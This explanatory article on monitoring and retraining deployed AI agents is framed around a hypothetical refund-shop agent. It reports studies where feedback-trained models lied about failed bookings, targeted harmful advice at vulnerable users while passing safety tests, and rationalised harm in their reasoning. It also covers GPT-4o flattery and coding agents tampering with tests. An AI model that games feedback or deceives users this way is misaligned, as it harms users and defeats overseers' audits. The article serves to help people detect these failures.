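| Advice on a risky choice | Replies after they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
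| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, learned it too.

The booking test bears most directly on Cursor's argument. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. The user tended to give the model a bad rating if it admitted the error, but gave it a good one if it claimed to have made the booking. A real customer would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the rating that trained the model. The refund shop has the same problem when its agent promises a payment that never arrives.

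Parts of the simulation were artificial, since real booking tools do not fail every time and risky choices do not reliably make users happier. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge and did not try to estimate how often it would. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, involving real people, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading the people who checked their answers.

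### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of users, only 2% of whom responded positively to harmful advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, and the vulnerable users had traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist.

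The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and to give the others sound advice. Treating them differently earns the most reward because each group gets the reply it rates highly. Good feedback from 98% of users therefore does not protect the other 2% when something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups.

The trait a model uses to identify vulnerable users can be arbitrary. In one test, half of the users were vulnerable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in hints about their favourite colour. The model learned to target users who liked red. When the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the model learned to tell them apart by their next reply, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with others.

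Random audits are poor at detecting harm that is concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose the refund agent gives a bad reply to every one of the 2% of customers who would reward it, and to 5% of the rest. Its overall defect rate is 6.9%, just below the 7.2% at which the shop's CUSUM chart starts to climb, so the chart could miss the problem for a long time. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either, because when it was made to reason in writing before each reply, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

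Ratings from real users show part of the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations where Claude might have distorted a person's beliefs, made value judgements for them or scripted their personal decisions. Users rated all three kinds more favourably than the average conversation.

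The ratings were also above average where people appeared to have adopted false beliefs as a result, but well below average where people had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways they often said they regretted. This fits a modest version of Cursor's argument, in which users punish a harm once they recognise it. The evidence is only a correlation, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

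### When users like the result

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could react to a reply with a heart, and did so for about one reply in 1,000. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week, so hearts looked like a reasonable sign of satisfaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

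| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so at every turn, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

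Real users gave this version the most hearts even though they could see every goodbye. The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and it may be due more to the version's cheerful tone than to the goodbyes. But any irritation was too weak to show up in the total. A reward model had also accurately predicted the number of hearts for ten earlier models, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues suggest using it to help choose which models to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness and safety. Without those checks, it would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye.

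### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that pursues human approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of improving its responses. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

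The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, including changes to how it used memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks were therefore probably one of several causes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

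The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This A/B test was a weak check, like Cursor's test of Composer, because its measures included the same kind of clicks that were used in the reward. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

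OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Real users may have helped expose the fault, which would fit Cursor's argument, but only after the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

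### Remedies that can backfire

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent manipulation. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy test. They did improve the model's scores on the public safety tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on those tests.

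The second was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking test, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was shown the tool's error, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception, but it often left these conversations in the training data.

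A current model might catch more than the older one used as the judge in that experiment, but the general difficulty remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed results from attempts to train models not to manipulate people, and warns that training for truthfulness can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

Checks on how an agent got its result have worked better in programming, where a model can pass a task's tests by looking up the published solution or tampering with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the model's behaviour during each run, the share of tasks it solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Unlike flattery, these cheats leave obvious traces in the log.

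The refund shop could have a program compare every promised payment with the payment system's records. This would catch a false promise even if the customer hadn't noticed it, but not an agent that discouraged customers from claiming at all. To detect that, the shop could count how often each new version asks questions, refuses requests, hands cases to staff or ends a conversation without a decision. Cursor found Composer's needless questions by tracking a rate of this kind.

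### Whether edits are harder to game than ratings

An edit takes more effort than a click, and it contains an alternative written by a person. If the shop trains on the edited replies, by imitation or DPO, flattering the editor gains the model little, because the training target is whatever the editor writes. To exploit this feedback, the model would have to influence the editor's wording. That seems harder than getting a click, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

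The advantage shrinks when the operator reduces each edit to a score. The torn-jacket draft had four changes in ten tokens, an edit cost of 0.4. If the agent added a ten-token apology that staff left alone, the edit cost would fall to 0.2 even though the refund would still be wrong. A vague draft, such as "We will refund what we owe you", might need no edits. Training on edit cost could also reward errors that staff overlook, much as the booking test rewarded hidden failures.

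Programming tools provide some indirect evidence. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its Copilot code suggestions for the highest possible acceptance rate. It found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers accept readily but save them little work. It added other measures, including how many characters developers accept and then keep. A newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

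Kept text is harder to fake than a click, because the developer has to leave it in the code. But counting kept characters can reward a model for writing more. An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments until GitHub added a penalty. GitHub does not attribute the padding to its count of kept characters, though that count would also reward padding when developers don't bother to delete harmless comments. Composer's needless questions also arose from a reward based partly on edits.

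None of this evidence directly compares training on edits with training on ratings. GitHub changed its model and its measures at the same time, and Misra and colleagues compared several ways of learning from edits but did not include a model trained on ratings. A fair test would train the same model separately on each kind of feedback from the same people, then have auditors with access to the full records check how much of each improvement was real.

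## How corrections and retraining distort the evidence of drift

An agent can appear to work better than it does even if it never learns to exploit its feedback. At the refund shop, staff choose which drafts to correct, their corrections are used to train the next version of the agent, and that version influences what customers and staff do next. All of this changes the records the shop checks for drift.

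### People correct only what they notice

Leaving out edits made for taste, the correction rate is the product of two numbers:

correction rate = defect rate × share of defects noticed

Both can change at once:

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 150 |
| Share that staff notice | 60% | 30% |
| Drafts corrected | 60 | 45 |
| Defective drafts sent to customers | 40 | 105 |

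The correction rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, which looks like an improvement, while the number of bad replies reaching customers more than doubles.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test suggesting that attention can fall this far. In each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. These two rates come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these approvals with an automatic check.

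In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault passed the visible tests, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Participants fixed 50% of these hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 9.1% when one correct task came in between, though the second figure is based on only 11 tasks. If the pattern holds more widely, a better agent will make its reviewers less careful because they will see fewer failures.

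Correction rates also depend on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure instead of just marking the AI's figure as wrong. A team that redesigns its editing screen could therefore change its correction rate even if the agent stays the same.

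Relying too much on automated output is known as *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. People can also rely on automated output too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they had made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas the shop's staff start from the agent's draft.

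The main remedy is random auditing, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. In the example above, the auditor would expect to find 7.5 defects a day instead of 5. At three minutes a draft, auditing 50 drafts a day takes 2.5 hours.

Auditors also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. The trend is still visible if the auditor's catch rate stays constant. An auditor who always catches 80% of defects would record a rise from 10% to 15% as one from 8% to 12%. To keep the catch rate steady, the shop should avoid telling the auditor, whether a person or a judge model, how well the agent has been doing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that AI reviewers made 7.2 fewer checks per draft when told that the error rate was 3% than when told the true rate of 30%.

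The shop can also measure what share of defects staff notice. It can plant drafts with known defects among those staff review, and stop any they approve. If staff correct 30 of 100 planted defects, a correction rate of 4.5% implies a defect rate of 4.5% / 0.30 = 15%. With so few planted drafts, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21%. The estimate also assumes that the planted defects are as easy to spot as the real ones.

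### Corrections come from the cases that get reviewed

Many companies have people review only some of an agent's work. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model at Pinterest that scores posts for a type of low quality. Posts with high scores go to human reviewers. The rest pass automatically, and people label only a sample of them. The model's scores therefore determine which of its mistakes people see. If it starts giving low scores to a new kind of bad post, those posts mostly disappear from the review data, and retraining on that data may make the model miss more of them.

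The refund shop would face the same problem if staff reviewed only the 200 drafts a day that the agent was least sure about, and the other 800 went out automatically. An auditor could check a random 40 of those 800:

| Drafts | Number | Chance of a check | Defects found | Weight | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 200 | 100% | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Sent automatically | 800 | 5% | 2 | 20 | 40 |

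Dividing the 42 defects by the 240 checked drafts gives a defect rate of 17.5%, which is far too high. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each checked draft as 1 divided by its chance of being checked. Each audited draft then counts as 20 drafts, and the estimate is 80 defects in 1,000 drafts, or 8%. The unweighted rate would also change whenever the shop reviewed more or fewer drafts, even if the agent stayed the same.

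This method works only if every draft has some chance of being checked, because weighting can't correct for a type of draft that nobody ever checks. The shop also has to record each draft's chance at the time, as Gao and colleagues do.

The cost is a noisier estimate. One more defect among the 40 audited drafts would raise it from 8% to 10%. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / 16,200 = 62

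The 240 checked drafts therefore give an estimate about as precise as 62 drafts chosen with equal probability would. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. Limiting weights to 10 would raise the shop's weighted average from 8% to 10%.

The weights are much less reliable when an operator has to estimate the probabilities. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines the bias from studying a model's reasoning only on questions it answered correctly. Weights based on estimated selection probabilities removed just 23% to 34% of the gap between the selected questions and the full set.

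Customer ratings have this problem because customers decide whether to respond. Suppose 1,000 replies receive 20 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The ratings alone can't show how many replies were good. If 2.5% of satisfied customers and 30% of dissatisfied ones responded, 800 replies were good. If the response rates were 5% and 10%, only 400 were.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated ratings of this kind on a public dataset. The plain average was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough information about response rates was off by 4 to 13 points, while versions without that information were off by 22 to 33. The refund shop could get this information from a random audit.

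People can also change what they review as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. More of their corrections would then come from unusual cases, even if the agent's errors had not changed.

Selection affects training as well as measurement. In the table above, 40 of the 42 corrections come from drafts the agent was unsure about, although half of the estimated defects are in the drafts sent automatically. The shop could multiply the training loss for the other two corrections by 20, but the model might then memorise them. Collecting more corrections from routine drafts would work better but take more auditing time.

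Training data don't have to match live traffic exactly, as long as the evaluation accounts for the difference. In an offline test on past data, Gao and colleagues compared a random mix of training examples with a mix that included more uncertain and recent cases, within limits that kept it close to normal traffic. They retrained the model each month and tested it on the following month's data. If the lowest-scoring half of posts had passed automatically, the model trained on the random mix would have missed 17.7% of the bad posts, compared with 13.3% for the model trained on the other mix.

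### The agent changes what people ask and write

Staff who read long apologies all day may start to see them as normal. Customers may learn which phrases get a quick refund. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that influence the data used to train their successors.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data when a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on an example z. Retraining chooses the parameters that do best on the data produced under the current model:

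θ(next) = the value of θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over z from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that arise while it is in use, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
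- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < γ/β, because each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge.

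Their one-variable example can describe the length of an apology. Let θ be the number of sentences in the agent's apology, and assume that staff edit it to 1 + εθ sentences. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Each retraining sets the new length to 1 + εθ:

| Retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
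| ε = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | Grows without limit |

In practice, somebody would stop the second agent before its apologies filled the page. The first case is harder to notice. Once the agent writes two sentences, staff make no edits, although staff who had never seen a draft would have written only one. The edits can't show whether customers prefer one sentence or two.

A stable model may still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces.

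Retraining can also make a prediction swing back and forth. Suppose customers attach photos only when asked, and the agent asks only if it predicts that fewer than half of them will attach one. If it predicts that everyone will attach a photo, it doesn't ask and nobody does. After retraining, it predicts that nobody will, so it asks and everybody does. A penalty on large changes reduces these swings. If each retraining moved the prediction only a tenth of the way towards the new data, it would hover around 50%. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this kind of penalty as a way to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. But when ε is 1.5, the penalty would slow the growth of the apologies without stopping it.

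The convergence condition is a poor guide to when an actual agent will stabilize, because a large language model's loss lacks the required curvature. Perdomo and colleagues' experiments used a simple credit-scoring model and simulated loan applicants. A later result, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), applies to any method that updates the model as data arrive and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model.

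The shop can measure how much drift the agent is causing by keeping a random 5% of customers on an unchanged version as a *holdout*. If gift-card questions become more common in both groups, the cause is probably outside the agent. If they increase only among customers who use the retrained agent, the agent is probably the cause. Rao and colleagues raise the question of tighter loops between monitoring and intervention in their survey. A holdout partly answers it, because an operator without one can mistake the effects of its own retraining for outside drift.

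Customers should stay in the same group for months, because habits take time to change. Each group's drafts should have their own editors, because staff who see the new agent's long apologies will edit the old agent's drafts differently. The "unchanged" agent will still need corrections to its policy text. A shop that rents its model may also lose access to the old version.

If retraining has lowered the defect rate by 3 percentage points, keeping 50 drafts a day on the old agent exposes the holdout customers to about 550 extra defects a year. Auditing all 50 takes another 2.5 hours a day. With 50 audited drafts a day in each group, the shop could detect a difference of 2 to 3 points after 30 days.

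### A moving baseline absorbs slow decline

Many monitors compare the latest data with recent data, so they don't keep raising alarms about a change the operator has already accepted. But small losses can then add up unnoticed, as they can when a release gate compares each version only with the previous one.

Suppose the refund agent's defect rate rises by half a percentage point a month, and the shop raises an alarm if the rate is more than 2 points above the average of the previous three months:

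| Month | Defect rate | Average of previous three months | Gap | Gap from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (launch) | 5% | – | – | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 8% | 7% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 12 | 11% | 10% | 1 point | 6 points |

The defect rate never exceeds the moving baseline by more than 1 point, so the alarm never goes off, even though the rate more than doubles. An alarm based on the launch rate would go off in month 5. In general, a baseline that averages the previous k months lags a steadily worsening rate by (k + 1)/2 months. With a three-month baseline and a 2-point tolerance, the defect rate could rise by almost 1 point every month without triggering an alarm.

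The system that Morandi and Viswanathan propose has a similar weakness. It compares the mix of topics in each batch with that of the previous batch and regroups the topics if the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds 0.05. The holiday rise in gift-card requests scored 0.06, which would trigger the rule if the rise happened between two consecutive batches. If the same rise were spread evenly over ten batches, no single step would score above 0.002, so the rule would not trigger. Morandi and Viswanathan have not yet tested the rule on live traffic.

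A fixed reference set, like the old cases in the release gate, avoids the problem. If the shop saves 300 requests at launch and a person spends three minutes scoring each of a new version's replies, every test takes 15 hours. The set also lacks new kinds of request and, like the judge's anchors, goes out of date when the policy changes. When the shop corrects the outdated answers, it should score the current agent against both the old and new ones to separate a change in the test from a change in the agent. If the shop repeatedly uses the same 300 requests to choose between versions, the chosen versions' scores will become too optimistic, so it should keep some requests only for occasional checks.

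A moving baseline is still useful for detecting sudden changes. The shop can use one alongside the fixed set and keep comparing its random audits with the launch rate.

### When training and monitoring use the same signal

Suppose the shop trains its agent on staff edits and also uses the correction rate to monitor quality. Staff notice 80% of wrong amounts but only 30% of policy errors, roughly the difference that Beck and colleagues found between easy and hard errors. Most corrections therefore concern amounts, and retraining eliminates those errors. Meanwhile, a policy change that the agent handles badly makes policy errors more common:

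| Share of drafts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts | 6% | 0% |
| Policy errors | 4% | 15% |
| All defects | 10% | 15% |
| Correction rate | 6% | 4.5% |

The totals are the same as in the first example, but here the staff are as careful as ever. The share of defects they notice has halved because training removed the kind they were good at spotting. Unlike Composer, which asked needless questions, the agent hasn't exploited anything. A better sequential test would not help, because the correction rate really has fallen. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Participants in NIST's workshops named it as a challenge for monitoring.

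The remedy is to train on one signal and monitor with another. The shop could train on staff edits and have someone audit a random sample of drafts against the written policy and the payment records. If it uses a judge model to reward the agent, it should use a different one for monitoring, though the two judges may still miss the same errors.

The drawback is that the shop gives up some of its best training data. Its auditor checks 18,250 drafts a year, chosen without the selection bias that affects staff edits, and these drafts could help to correct that bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes a version of DPO that uses a smaller set of human-labelled pairs to estimate and subtract the bias in a larger set labelled by AI.

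One compromise is to randomly assign drafts, before each audit, either to training or to monitoring only. If 10 of the 50 daily drafts went to training, the shop would gain 3,650 training examples a year, but its CUSUM chart would take about 25% longer to detect a given rise in defects because it would receive 40 results a day instead of 50. Different auditors should check the two groups. If the same auditor checks both, the agent may learn to avoid only the errors that auditor catches, and the monitoring audit will miss the rest.
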